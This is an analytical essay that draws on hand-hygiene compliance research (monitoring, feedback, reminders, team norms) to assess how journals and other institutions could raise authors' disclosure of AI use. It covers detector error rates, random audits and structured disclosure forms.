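Hand cleaning rose sharply when monitoring began and kept improving until about month 20. It then declined, and three years into the project it was back to its first-month level (UCLA Anderson Review), which was still well above the level before monitoring. Staats and colleagues report that the badges helped more in units where staff already complied more often, and take this as a sign that monitoring works best where social norms are already strong.

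In nine units, the hospital stopped monitoring individuals but continued to count how often people used the dispensers. Use fell below what it had been before the badges were introduced. The researchers think monitoring may have "crowded out" the staff's own motivation. On this account, a nurse who used to clean her hands to protect patients starts doing it because the badge is recording her. She loses that reason when the badge is removed, and doesn't regain the original one. Dai said in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the team had predicted this from earlier research but had no data on the underlying psychology.

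Other explanations are possible:

- Staff may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene.
- The badges may have served as reminders, and staff who had come to rely on them may have forgotten more often without them.
- The nine units may have had other problems, such as budget cuts or a change of manager, that both ended the monitoring and reduced hand cleaning.

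If compliance fell only because staff lost a reminder, it should recover as they get used to working without it. If crowding out is the cause, the decline should last longer. A hospital could test the last explanation by randomly choosing which units lose their badges.

A fall below the starting level also seems unusual. *Should automated electronic hand-hygiene monitoring systems be implemented in routine patient care?* (Gould, Hawker and colleagues, 2024), a review of 43 publications on electronic monitoring, found that compliance usually returned to its original level once the intervention ended. In a British hospital that Tseng and colleagues describe, for instance, compliance rose from 73% to 83% with an electronic system and went back to 73% without it. Most of the studies lasted less than a year, though, and crowding out may take longer to develop. Either pattern, a return to the starting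 level or a fall below it, suggests that monitoring does not create a lasting habit.

Even permanent monitoring is incomplete. Purssell and colleagues point out that most electronic systems miss two of WHO's five moments for hand hygiene, those before aseptic procedures and after exposure to body fluids. It may also matter whether the system can identify individuals. Tseng and colleagues' review includes a small Hong Kong unit where registered nurses with named badges complied 36.1% of the time, compared with 23.7% for nurses who shared badges. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff may care less about a record that nobody can trace to them.

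### What an editor could monitor

An auditor on a ward can see when staff should clean their hands, but an editor can't see whether a manuscript required disclosure. To find out, she could look for signs of AI in the text, examine how the authors wrote it, or ask them for records of their AI use.

All three take place after the writing, which changes how the observer effect would work. Nurses can change their behavior while an auditor is present, but authors usually have to decide about disclosure before they know whether anyone will check their manuscript. If a journal announces that it will check some manuscripts at random, every author has the same reason to comply, and the checked manuscripts should be typical of the rest. They would then give a fair picture of compliance under that policy, which a visible auditor on a ward can't do.

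This depends on authors believing that a check is possible and could reveal something. Since people seem to disclose because they expect to be found out, announcing checks without doing any might raise disclosure for a while, until authors noticed that nobody they knew had been checked.

### How often detectors are wrong

An AI text detector can miss AI text, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging text that a person wrote. Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which the detector flags it. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. A detector that catches 90% of AI text may therefore be excellent or useless, depending on its false alarm rate at the same threshold.

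Researchers can measure a detector's false alarm rate by running it on text from before ChatGPT, which was almost certainly written by humans. Evanko and Di Natale found a rate of 0.22% this way, which is low enough for a journal to screen thousands of manuscripts without falsely accusing many authors. The rate may not stay that low, because authors who read a lot of AI-generated text may start to write more like it, and the detector's maker may change the software.

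A detector's misses are harder to measure because researchers rarely know which authors used AI. They can partly check by looking at articles whose authors disclosed it. The detector that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged only six of 15 such articles, or 40%. But in some of the other nine, the authors may have used AI only to correct a few sentences, which could leave those articles below the study's 10% threshold.

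These two studies used different texts and thresholds, so their results don't describe the performance of a single detector. A journal that wants to use a detector should measure both error rates on its own manuscripts. It could run the detector on papers from before 2022, then on copies of the same papers that a current model has edited, translated or partly rewritten. People who want to hide their AI use can alter the text to avoid detection, so the detector will probably miss more in practice than in such a test.

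Early detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. A detector can have a low average error rate and still make this mistake often. Suppose it wrongly flags 70 of 7,000 human manuscripts, or 1%. If 2,000 of the manuscripts come from non-native writers and 60 of those are flagged, the error rate for non-native writers is 3%, compared with 0.2% (10 of 5,000) for everyone else. A journal could find such a difference by testing the detector on older papers grouped by the authors' first language or country, although country is only a rough guide to language.

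Non-native writers also have more reason to use AI for translation and editing, so a detector may correctly flag more of their manuscripts even if it is equally accurate for everyone. If the journal allows such help without disclosure, these authors will have to answer more questions despite having broken no rule.

### From a flag to a missing disclosure

A fairly accurate detector of AI text can still poorly identify who has broken a disclosure rule. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 3,000 contain AI text. The journal requires disclosure for 1,000 of those, while the other 2,000 contain only AI editing that it permits without disclosure. The detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

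| Type of manuscript | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI text, disclosure required | 1,000 | 900 |
| AI text, disclosure not required | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| No AI text | 7,000 | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,770 |

Only 900 of the 2,770 flagged manuscripts, or 32%, require disclosure, and the detector misses another 100 that do. A better detector would hardly change the percentage, because it would still detect AI text rather than breaches of the rule. Even a perfect one would flag all 3,000 manuscripts with AI text, and only 1,000 of them, or 33%, would require disclosure.

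Some authors who had to disclose will have done so. If a fifth did, and nobody else disclosed anything, 180 of the flagged manuscripts would include a disclosure. Of the 2,590 without one, 720 (28%) would break the rule. An editor who treated all 2,590 as violations would be wrong about seven times in ten.

The calculation assumes that the detector catches all kinds of AI text equally well, but it may be better at finding whole paragraphs that a model wrote than sentences in which a model only corrected the grammar. If it caught 99% of the manuscripts that required disclosure but only half of those with permitted editing, 990 of its 2,060 flags (48%) would concern manuscripts that required disclosure. That share is clearly higher than in the original calculation, but still less than half.

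The wording of the rule has a much larger effect. If the journal required disclosure of any AI text, including corrected grammar, 2,700 of the original 2,770 flags (97%) would be on manuscripts that needed a disclosure. A broad rule is therefore much easier to monitor, although it also produces many disclosures of polishing. Under Mohapatra and Pruthi's short list of mandatory tasks, a detector would miss some uses that must be disclosed, such as an AI-generated hypothesis that the author wrote up herself.

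Clinicians' reactions to electronic monitoring suggest how authors might react to mistaken flags. In some of the studies that Gould and colleagues reviewed, clinicians complained that the systems often prompted them to clean their hands when they thought it unnecessary, and they invariably concluded that the system was wrong. In the example, the detector would flag 1,870 authors whom the rule did not require to disclose anything. If the journal accused them all, they would probably start to dismiss the detector too, and might tell their colleagues to do the same.

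### Drafting histories

Many word processors can save earlier versions of a document, and some record changes in detail. An editor could use this drafting history to see whether a paragraph developed over several days or appeared all at once.

A paragraph that appears all at once in a document's version history may come from a chatbot, or the author may have pasted it from her notes, an earlier paper or a co-author's email. Text that appears gradually may also be AI-generated, since someone can type it out by hand. The history also shows little about AI use outside the document, such as a discussion with a chatbot about how to interpret the results. It is most useful for supporting an author's account, for example when a non-native writer wants to show that a detector wrongly flagged her text.

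Records from the AI tools are more informative, because they show what the author asked for and what the model produced. An editor could compare the output with the final text and decide whether the disclosure rule covered it. Employers can get these records more easily than journals can. A newspaper or law firm that supplies its staff with AI tools may be able to log their use automatically, though it will miss any use of private accounts. A journal usually has to ask the authors, who may have deleted the records or never saved them.

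Both kinds of record can contain confidential material, including unpublished ideas, patient data or a client's instructions. Collecting them from everyone would be intrusive, and most would come from people who had done nothing wrong. It would also take up more of the authors' time.

### Random audits

A journal could ask for records from a small random sample of authors instead. It would tell all authors in advance which records to keep and for how long, and select manuscripts after deciding whether to publish them. An editor would read the records, ask the authors about anything unclear and judge whether the manuscript required a disclosure. The journal could then count the opportunities for disclosure, which it needs for a compliance rate and currently lacks.

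The main difficulty is sample size. If the journal in the example audited 200 of its 10,000 manuscripts, it could expect to find about 20 that required disclosure. If five of those 20 included a disclosure, the estimated compliance rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the journal would need nearly 300 manuscripts that required disclosure, which means auditing almost 3,000.

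A detector can make the audits more efficient. Among 200 randomly chosen flagged manuscripts, about 65 would require disclosure, more than three times as many as among 200 chosen from all manuscripts. The flag would only make an audit more likely, and the editor would still base her decision on the records. The journal should also audit some unflagged manuscripts to find out what the detector misses. Only about one in 72 of these would require disclosure, so the journal would need a large sample to estimate precisely how many the detector misses.

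If the journal publishes a compliance rate, it also has to correct for checking flagged manuscripts more often. Suppose 900 flagged and 100 unflagged manuscripts required disclosure, and authors disclosed in 30% of the flagged ones and 10% of the unflagged ones. The overall rate would be 28%, but a plain average of the two percentages would give 20%.

Manuscripts with no chat records would be the hardest to classify, because the author may have used no AI or may have deleted her chats. The journal could ask for a drafting history, but many honest authors won't have one. Counting missing records as violations would punish authors who kept poor records along with those who concealed AI use, while ignoring these manuscripts would probably make the compliance rate too high. The journal could instead report a range. For example, if 20 audited manuscripts clearly required disclosure, ten of them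 included it, and another ten manuscripts had neither a disclosure nor usable records, compliance would be between 33% (if all of the last ten required disclosure) and 50% (if none did).

The journal should not keep the audits secret. Purssell and colleagues note that WHO advises against covert audits of hand hygiene because staff who find out may become resentful and lose trust. An author who learned that a journal had secretly run her manuscript through a detector might feel the same way. Secrecy would also eliminate the observer effect, since authors can't respond to a check they don't know about.

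If disclosure behaves like hand hygiene, it will fall once the audits stop, perhaps below its original level. A journal would therefore do better to audit 100 manuscripts every year than 500 in the first year and none afterwards. The smaller annual sample gives a rougher estimate of the disclosure rate, but authors continue to expect a check.

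## Prompts, easier procedures and feedback

Monitoring puts pressure on people who would otherwise skip a duty. Many others are willing to comply but forget, don't know exactly what to do or find it too much trouble. Hospitals have tried four measures that mainly help these people.

| Measure | Meaning | Cause of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A reminder at or near the moment when the duty arises | Forgetting |
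| Easier procedure | A change that reduces the time or effort of complying | Lack of time, inconvenience |
| Feedback | Telling people how often or how well they comply | Overestimating one's own compliance |
| Goal setting | Agreeing on a specific target or action | Good intentions without a plan |

Prompts include badges that vibrate at a patient's door, and easier procedures include keeping a bottle of hand rub on the bed. Hospitals usually introduce several measures at once, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. None of the four measures by itself reduces the trust penalty for disclosing AI use.

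### The Feedback Intervention Trial

*The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)* (Fuller, Michie and colleagues, 2012) tested feedback combined with goal setting on 60 wards in 16 English and Welsh hospitals. Sixteen of the wards were intensive care units and 44 mainly cared for elderly patients. All the hospitals already took part in a national campaign that put hand rub beside the beds, displayed posters and gave staff feedback at least every six months. The trial therefore measured how much more intensive feedback adds to an ordinary campaign.

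On each ward, a coordinator, typically a junior sister or infection control nurse, was supposed to repeat a four-week cycle:

1. In the first week, she watched a nurse or healthcare assistant for 20 minutes, gave feedback immediately and helped the person plan how to avoid any mistakes she had seen.
2. In the second week, she did the same with a doctor or another professional.
3. In the third week, she watched everyone who entered one area of the ward for 20 minutes, without commenting.
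4. In the fourth week, she presented those results at a ward meeting, where staff agreed on a plan for the group.

The plans were specific. For example, someone who had skipped hand hygiene after touching a patient's equipment but not the patient would plan to use hand rub in that situation too. Staff who complied every time received a certificate for their annual appraisal. If staff missed two or more opportunities to clean their hands, the coordinator observed them again within a month.

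Separate observers measured the results by covertly watching each ward for an hour every six weeks, without knowing which wards had started the programme. In intensive care, the odds ratio for compliance was 1.44, which would mean a rise from 50% to 59%, or from 70% to 77%. On the elderly care wards it was 1.06, a gain of about one percentage point that could easily be due to chance. Soap purchases rose by about 30% in intensive care, which supports the observers' figures, but hand rub purchases did not clearly rise, and many wards lacked usable purchasing records.

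Compliance declined across the whole trial. Fuller and colleagues estimate that compliance in intensive care units fell from 63% to 61% with the programme and would have fallen to 52% without it. Feedback may therefore have done more to prevent a decline than to raise compliance above its starting level.

The programme was difficult to run. Only 33 wards started it, on average five months late, and 11 wards never sent anyone to the training. Coordinators were supposed to return a form after each session, but the researchers received only about a fifth of them (974 of 4,968). In intensive care, compliance was higher in months when coordinators returned more forms. This could mean that more feedback works better, or that staff in well-run units are more likely both to return forms and to clean their hands. The elderly care wards showed no such relationship.

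The gains of up to 18 points among the wards that carried out the programme probably overstate the effect of the feedback. In the intensive care units that eventually started it, the odds of compliance were 1.70 times their original level after randomisation but before the first cycle, and 2.09 times afterwards. From a starting rate of 50%, those odds ratios correspond to compliance of 63% and 68%, so about 13 of the 18 points came before the first cycle. Staff may have improved because they knew the programme was coming, or these units may have been improving anyway.

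### More feedback in a hospital that already had a strong programme

Geneva University Hospitals, where WHO's model originated, carried out a cluster randomised trial on 67 wards. All continued the usual hand hygiene programme. One group of wards also received enhanced feedback, and another received the feedback and encouraged patients to participate. Twelve infection control nurses recorded 12,579 opportunities for hand hygiene over a 15-month baseline period and a two-year intervention.

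Hand hygiene compliance rose from 65% to 75% on wards with enhanced feedback and from 66% to 77% on wards with feedback and patient participation, but it also rose from 66% to 73% on the control wards. The estimated gain over the control wards was 3 percentage points for feedback, with a plausible range of 0 to 7, and 4 points for the combination, with a range of 1 to 8. The researchers considered neither gain clinically significant. Without the control wards, they might have attributed the whole 10-point rise to feedback.

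The researchers suspect that staff on the control wards learned from colleagues elsewhere in the hospital. If so, the true effect could be somewhat larger than 3 points. Fuller and colleagues reduced this problem by having every participating ward in a hospital start at the same time. The larger effect they found in intensive care may also reflect the type of ward. But in both trials, the gain from adding feedback to an existing campaign was modest.

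### Video auditing with a public scoreboard

*Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (Armellino, Hussain and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger increase in one 17-bed intensive care unit. Cameras covered every sink and dispenser, and sensors in the doorways detected people entering and leaving. Remote auditors watched the video and recorded a pass if the person cleaned their hands and a fail if not.

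For the first 16 weeks, staff received no feedback, and the pass rate was 6.5%. The hospital then displayed the results continuously on electronic boards in the hallways and emailed summaries to supervisors. The pass rate was 81.6% over the next 16 weeks and 87.9% over the following 75 weeks.

The study had no control group, so it can't exclude other causes. A gradual trend is unlikely to explain such a sudden rise, but the unit changed more than one thing at the same time. Both staff and their supervisors could see the group's results. Some staff may have complied more often because the boards showed them how rarely they had been complying, and others because their supervisors now knew.

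According to Infection Control Today, the hospital worked with Arrowsight, the company that developed the video system, and used a very strict definition of hand hygiene. The strict definition may help explain the low starting rate. It wouldn't produce an increase by itself, but staff may have learned what the auditors counted as a pass. Arrowsight also had a commercial interest in a good result.

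Still, the cameras were already running during the first 16 weeks, so recording alone did not produce high compliance. Electronic counting alone also seems insufficient. *Hand hygiene behavior change*, a 2023 review and pilot study of automated reminders, reports that compliance stayed low when hospitals used electronic counters without feedback and rose only with individual feedback.

Video auditing was also expensive. Luangasanatip and colleagues put its cost at $50,000, or $4,669 per 1,000 days of bed use. That was the highest rate among the programmes whose cost they could calculate; the lowest was about $225. *Candid camera boosts HCW hand hygiene rates* reports that the hospital did not extend the system beyond intensive care because of the expense.

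### What the pooled results show

Reviews that combine many studies find smaller effects. Luangasanatip and colleagues pooled two randomised trials that added goal setting to WHO's programme and found an odds ratio of 1.35, which would raise compliance from 50% to 57%, with a plausible range of 51% to 64%. One trial was Fuller and colleagues'. The other, a Dutch trial, also worked through ward teams and their leaders, so some of the gain may come from leadership rather than from the goals.

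They also carried out a network meta-analysis, which can compare two measures that no study has compared directly. If some studies compare WHO's programme with no programme, and others compare an enhanced version with no programme, the analysis compares the two versions by how each did against no programme. This works only if the studies are similar enough in other ways.

The network analysis estimated an odds ratio of 6.5 for WHO's programme compared with no programme, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 32. In a hospital with 40% compliance, the programme could therefore raise the rate to between 51% and 96%. The analysis also estimated that adding goals, incentives or accountability would multiply the odds of compliance by a further 1.8, but the range was 0.2 to 12, so the additions could have made compliance worse.

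Gould, Moralejo and colleagues (2017) reached more cautious conclusions in *Interventions to improve hand hygiene compliance in patient care*. Their review of 26 studies was published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. They considered the studies too different to pool and instead rated how certain the evidence was. A moderate rating means that further research may change the estimate, and a low rating means that it probably will.

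| Measure | Studies | Effect on compliance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand rub close to where staff use it | 1 | Probably a slight improvement | Moderate |
| Feedback | 6 | Possible improvement | Low |
| Cues, such as signs or scent | 3 | Possible slight improvement | Low |
| Education | 2 | Possible improvement | Low |
| WHO's full programme | 5 | Unclear | Very low |
| WHO's programme with additions | 6 | Possible slight improvement | Low |

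The ratings describe confidence in an effect, not its size. Hand rub placement has the best rating, but that rating rests on a single study at one centre, and the expected improvement is slight. WHO's full programme has a very low rating because the studies could not reliably show how well it works, so it may still be effective.

Feedback has been studied much more in other kinds of medical work. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2025) covers 292 randomised trials, most of which tried to change how doctors prescribe drugs or order tests. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points. The median gain was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the measured outcomes did not improve. The average is higher partly because it gives more weight to larger studies.

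An institution that wants more disclosure may learn more from these trials than from any single hand hygiene study, because the trials cover many professional duties. They suggest that feedback usually helps a little but rarely changes behaviour much. Even for hand hygiene, *WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care* (2025) lists the role of systematic monitoring and feedback as a research question.

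### Reminders at the right moment

Telling staff immediately that they have missed a chance to clean their hands is both a prompt and feedback. In a trial by Fisher and colleagues, included in the review by Luangasanatip and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned individual staff to receive both audio reminders and personal feedback, or neither. Sensors at the doors of patients' rooms recorded a gain in compliance of 6.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 11.1. A Canadian trial on 30 hospital units combined education, feedback and visual reminders, with a similar gain of 6.3 points. Neither trial shows how much of the gain came from the reminders and how much from the feedback.

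The timing of feedback may matter more than the amount of information in it. Tseng and colleagues describe a study by Storey and colleagues on three wards, where badges changed from green to amber to red if the wearer did not clean their hands. Compliance tripled to 66.5% and stayed up after the coloured signals stopped. It fell in a later phase, when staff received tables and graphs of their past performance. But this phase always came last, so staff may have lost interest in the project by then.

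Immediate feedback from a person has produced weaker results. *Auditor perspectives on barriers to achieving healthcare worker hand hygiene compliance goals* (2025) notes that some studies found no significant improvement when auditors corrected staff on the spot. One example is Livshiz-Riven and colleagues' comparison of visits with and without verbal feedback in an Israeli unit. A badge may work better because it signals at every opportunity, whereas an auditor soon leaves the ward.

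Some staff avoid the need for reminders by following a simple routine. *Learning hand hygiene from the champions* (2024) reports interviews with healthcare workers about what helped them comply. Many mentioned habit, and some wanted set procedures that specify when to clean their hands. One recommended always doing so on entering a patient's room, even if no task there required it. This routine means cleaning hands more often than necessary, but staff don't have to decide each time.

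Staff consider convenience especially important. In *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward Hand Hygiene Among Nursing Students and Nurses* (2025), registered nurses rated the effectiveness of easy access to hand rub at 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for simple and clear instructions. These ratings are opinions, not measured effects, but they agree with the Cochrane rating for hand rub placement. Staff may also find fault with reminders and training that they accept in principle. *Healthcare workers' perceptions of health worker-related interventions to improve compliance* (2026), a synthesis of interview studies on the care of newborns and infants, found that staff wanted more practical training that included everyone on the ward.

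### A required question at submission

The simplest prompt for disclosure is a required yes-or-no question about AI on the manuscript submission form. Authors can't forget to answer it, because the system won't accept the manuscript until they do. It is also much easier to carry out consistently than Fuller and colleagues' programme, which requires a ward coordinator to find 20 minutes every week. Submission software shows the question to every author with almost no extra work.

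The BMJ and JAMA journals already ask every author about AI use, yet few disclose any, so a question alone is not enough. One weakness is that the question may come months after the author used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) discusses an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with the AI's. A journal could reduce this problem by telling authors in its instructions to keep a short note of their AI use as they write.

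A bare yes-or-no question also leaves authors to decide what counts. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a disclosure statement. One said of language correction that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". She later remembered that she had also used AI to come up with titles. If a form had asked her only a yes-or-no question, she might have answered "no" in good faith.

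Several changes to the form could help:

- Ask about specific tasks, such as translating, drafting, analysing data and making figures.
- Say next to each task whether the journal requires disclosure.
- Offer a "not sure" option with space for a short description, and let an editor decide.
- Ask every co-author to confirm the answers, since the person submitting may not know what the others did.
- Print a statement in every article, including those whose authors used no AI.

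The last change would keep honest authors from standing out, because a disclosure would be one of several normal answers. This might reduce the trust penalty, although the experiments so far don't show that it would.

Follow-up questions can also discourage honest disclosure. If only a "yes" opens five more boxes, a tired author can save several minutes by falsely answering "no". Asking every author the same short list of questions removes most of that incentive. A journal could then request further details only for uses that affect the results, such as generating synthetic data.

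The same approach could work outside journals. A newspaper's publishing software could require journalists to answer a question about AI use before an article goes online. A law firm could add the question to the checklist that lawyers complete before filing a brief, even if the court doesn't require disclosure, so that the responsible partner knows what to check. Journalists and lawyers would usually answer closer to the time of writing than scientists do, which should make their answers more accurate.

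### Standard wording and the DAISY tool

Some authors know they should disclose AI use but don't know how to phrase it. Standard wording helps. An author who used AI only for translation could select a sentence such as "The authors used an AI model to translate the manuscript and checked the translation." She wouldn't have to guess how much detail the journal wants or worry that an unusual phrase will sound like an admission of guilt.

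Ahmetoglu and colleagues developed DAISY, an online form that turns an author's answers into a one-paragraph disclosure statement that the author can edit. Authors rate how much AI contributed to each of six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, writing, figures and tables, and language editing. They can add details about where they used AI, name the tools, describe how they checked the output and confirm that they take responsibility for the content. The researchers estimate that filling in the form takes five to ten minutes.

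The researchers tested DAISY with 31 academics, each of whom chose a paper they had co-written. The participants first wrote a disclosure statement without help, then used DAISY to generate one, which they could edit. The researchers gave each statement one point for each of six elements it included.

| Element | Written without help | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI tool | 48% | 81% |
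| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper the authors used AI | 16% | 81% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Extent of AI use | 13% | 74% |
| Responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |

The average score rose from 1.90 to 4.42 out of 6, and was 4.19 after editing. Before writing, participants had read a definition telling them to include five of the six elements, all but the extent of AI use. Most still left out where they had used AI and who was responsible. Instructions seem to be less effective than a form with a separate field for each answer, much as a poster about hand hygiene may be less effective than a bottle of hand rub beside the bed.

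The form also prompted authors to disclose AI use they had not mentioned. One participant first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar and that the authors had written all the content. In the statement produced with DAISY, the participant disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Another participant initially thought no disclosure was necessary, but decided while filling in the form that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers should count. These authors may have forgotten some of their AI use or considered it too minor to mention, and a form can help in both cases.

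Participants did not seem less comfortable with the more detailed statements. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their comfort with using the statement in a real manuscript at 6.7 for statements written without DAISY, 7.2 for generated statements and 8.0 for generated statements they had edited. These differences could be due to chance. Fifteen participants preferred the edited version, nine preferred to write their own and seven chose the generated one. Some found the generated text awkward, and one worried that reviewers might misinterpret words such as "few".

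The study has several limits. Everyone wrote their own statement first, so practice alone may have improved the second one. Some improvement was also to be expected because DAISY asks for most of the elements the researchers counted, as they acknowledge. The lead researcher scored the statements herself. Participants were not submitting their papers, so they did not have to worry about how reviewers would react.

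More importantly, the researchers asked every participant to write a statement, so the study shows that a form can improve what people disclose, but not whether it persuades more people to disclose. Hospitals must also distinguish between how often staff clean their hands and how well they do it. *Multimodal Assessment of Hand Hygiene Quality* (2026) describes 71 Romanian hospital workers who received visual feedback from a system on how well they had cleaned their hands. A measure of biological residue on their hands fell by 24% during the four weeks of feedback. Such feedback is useful when staff clean their hands badly, but it doesn't help patients whose nurse skips hand hygiene altogether.

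### Forms and boilerplate

One objection to standard forms is that authors may tick the same boxes every time and readers may learn to ignore the resulting statements. The 95 conference submissions with an identical disclosure suggest that authors already write boilerplate without a form. Some of DAISY's users said they would rather ask their usual chatbot to write the statement, but it could produce a convincing paragraph without any information about what other AI tools or co-authors had contributed.

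Identical wording is harmless if the information is correct, but it probably wasn't correct in every one of the 95 submissions. Two authors who used AI only for translation can use the same sentence, which makes their papers easier to compare. Ahmetoglu and colleagues recommend separating the decision about what to disclose from the wording. If a journal's software writes the sentence from an author's answers, she has no reason to copy someone else's statement, and the software can't add a use of AI that she didn't report.

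This doesn't stop authors from choosing the least embarrassing answer. One academic in the design sessions worried that "used to improve grammar" could hide much more substantial use. A form can make that answer more precise by asking whether AI only corrected existing sentences or also wrote new ones. No wording will stop an author from lying about her AI use, so the journal would have to compare some answers with the authors' records.

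Forms can also cause new omissions. DAISY had no category for searching or summarising the literature, and only three participants added this use by hand. Others may have used AI in the same way and left it out because the form did not list it. A text box for other uses would help a little, but a journal should also read the answers regularly and add common ones to the list.

The form should still be short. Every additional question improves the information from careful authors but takes up every author's time. One academic in the design sessions said that disclosure "should not be another obstacle". A ten-minute form is reasonable for a scientist who submits a few papers a year, but a journalist who publishes three articles a day would spend half an hour a day on it. A newspaper would need a form that takes a few seconds.

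### Reporting disclosure rates to departments

A university could also give its departments feedback, for example by telling each one every year how many of its papers disclosed AI use. This resembles the ward meetings in Fuller and colleagues' trial, and it might correct the common impression that nobody else discloses. Collecting the numbers would take little work if journals printed disclosures in a standard format that software could count.

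The main problem is that a disclosure rate is a share of all papers, including those that don't require disclosure, so feedback based on it can favor departments that comply less. Suppose two departments each publish 100 papers. In the first, 60 papers require disclosure of AI use, and 12 of them disclose it. In the second, 10 papers require disclosure, and eight of them disclose it. The first department has the higher disclosure rate, at 12% compared with 8%, but its compliance rate is 20%, compared with 80% in the second.

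An annual anonymous survey could estimate how many papers in each department required disclosure. But in small departments, the estimates would be very uncertain, and colleagues might guess who gave which answer. A university could avoid both problems by combining small departments or several years of results. It could also report the share of papers with any statement about AI, including a statement that the authors used none. Anyone can check this figure without knowing who used AI, although it doesn't show whether the statements are true.

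Cochrane found that feedback had larger effects when it covered an individual's own work rather than a team's, compared people with the best performers and came with a specific plan for improvement. It also worked better when people had more room to improve. An annual figure for a whole department would not show individuals how they were doing, and it probably would not come with a specific plan. Surprisingly, repeated feedback had smaller effects. Trials that repeated feedback may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that sending the same report every month would not help much.

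Journals could give individual feedback instead. If an author writes only that she "used ChatGPT", an editor or a simple program could ask her to add what ChatGPT did before the paper is published. She would learn exactly what to change while she can still correct the statement. Only authors who had disclosed something would get this feedback, though, so it would improve the quality of disclosures more than their number.

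### Testing a disclosure form

Journals could fairly easily test whether a better form increases disclosure. Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest that publishers try such tools in their real submission systems. A journal could randomly show each author either a yes-or-no question or a list of tasks, then compare disclosure rates. This wouldn't require the anonymous survey needed to distinguish the reasons authors don't disclose. The trial would also be simpler than those in hospitals, because authors rarely discuss the form with people submitting other manuscripts.

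Without a survey, the journal wouldn't know how many manuscripts required disclosure, but random assignment should make the share about the same in both groups. Suppose 6% of authors disclose AI use with the yes-or-no question and 9% with the list. If 30% of manuscripts required disclosure, compliance was 20% with the question and 30% with the list. If 60% did, it was 10% and 15%. Either way, compliance is one and a half times as high with the list, as long as the journal counts only the disclosures its rule requires. Otherwise, the list might appear to work only because it collects more reports of permitted grammar correction.

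About 1,200 manuscripts in each group would give the journal an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The BMJ journals received over 25,000 manuscripts in the period AlFayyad and colleagues studied, which was at most eight months, so these journals could collect enough in about a month. A longer trial would show whether authors who have seen the list several times start to click through it without reading it.

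## Social norms and the example of senior people

Authors fill in a submission form individually, but they also look at their colleagues to decide what to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow because they believe that enough of the people who matter to them follow it, and that enough of those people think they should. The psychologist Robert Cialdini calls what others do a descriptive norm and what others approve of an injunctive norm.

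A habit doesn't depend on what someone believes about their colleagues. A nurse who rubs her hands at every door out of habit would carry on even if her colleagues stopped. A rule is a written requirement that exists even if nobody follows it. An editor can write a disclosure rule in an afternoon, but she can't decide what authors believe about one another.

A rule can require something that a social norm discourages. Suppose a department's handbook tells researchers to disclose AI use in every paper. All 20 members use AI, none has seen a colleague disclose it, and the professor jokes that only people who can't write need a chatbot. A new researcher reads in the handbook that she must disclose her AI use, but learns from her colleagues that nobody does and that disclosing it would look bad.

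The low disclosure rate at journals that require disclosure may reflect a norm of not disclosing, but it could also mean that authors don't know the rule. To establish that a norm exists, researchers would have to ask authors what they think their colleagues do and approve of.

### Ward teams and their managers

The best hospital evidence on norms comes from a Dutch trial on 67 wards in three hospitals. Huis, Holleman and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining the effects of two different strategies for promoting hand hygiene*, describe how it worked. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards to a standard programme of education, reminders, feedback and better supplies. The other 30 were to receive the same programme plus measures aimed at the team and its manager:

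- The ward manager had four hours of training in coaching, made hand hygiene a priority and discussed the ward's results with the staff.
- The team held up to three meetings with an outside coach, where they agreed on a target.
- Nurses practised telling colleagues when they had skipped hand hygiene, and taking such comments well.
- Informal leaders on the ward set an example.

Students unobtrusively observed 10,785 opportunities for hand hygiene before the six-month programme, just after it and six months later.

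| Programme | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 42% | 46% |
| Standard plus team and leader measures | 20% | 53% | 53% |

Compliance rose by 14 percentage points more in wards with the team and leader measures than in standard wards. Six months later, the wards with those measures had kept their gain, but their advantage had shrunk to 10 points because the standard wards had continued to improve. When Huis and colleagues compared the wards' average rates at that point, the difference could have been due to chance.

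Ten of the 30 wards declined the extra measures, for reasons such as a vacant manager's post or a reorganisation. If the analysis counts them with the standard wards, compliance after six months was 59.5% with the extra measures and 44.1% without. This probably overstates the benefit, because wards that were willing and able to take part may have been easier to improve. The published averages imply that the ten wards reached only about 37%, compared with 46% on the wards assigned to the standard programme, although both groups received that programme.

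The trial tested a package of measures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from norms. Nurses on the wards with team meetings also felt better informed about their ward's compliance. The researchers used a questionnaire to look for the part of the package that worked, and 48% of the nurses returned it. Compliance had risen more after six months on wards where nurses said that colleagues spoke up about missed hand cleaning, or that the manager held staff accountable. But nurses may also start to speak up because their ward is improving. Among the wards that received the full package, the questionnaire answers did not predict which improved most, perhaps because all of them had received much the same treatment.

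The American guidance *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* also notes reports that working through unit managers improves compliance more than targeting individuals. The team's importance would help explain why electronic badges worked better in units with stronger norms.

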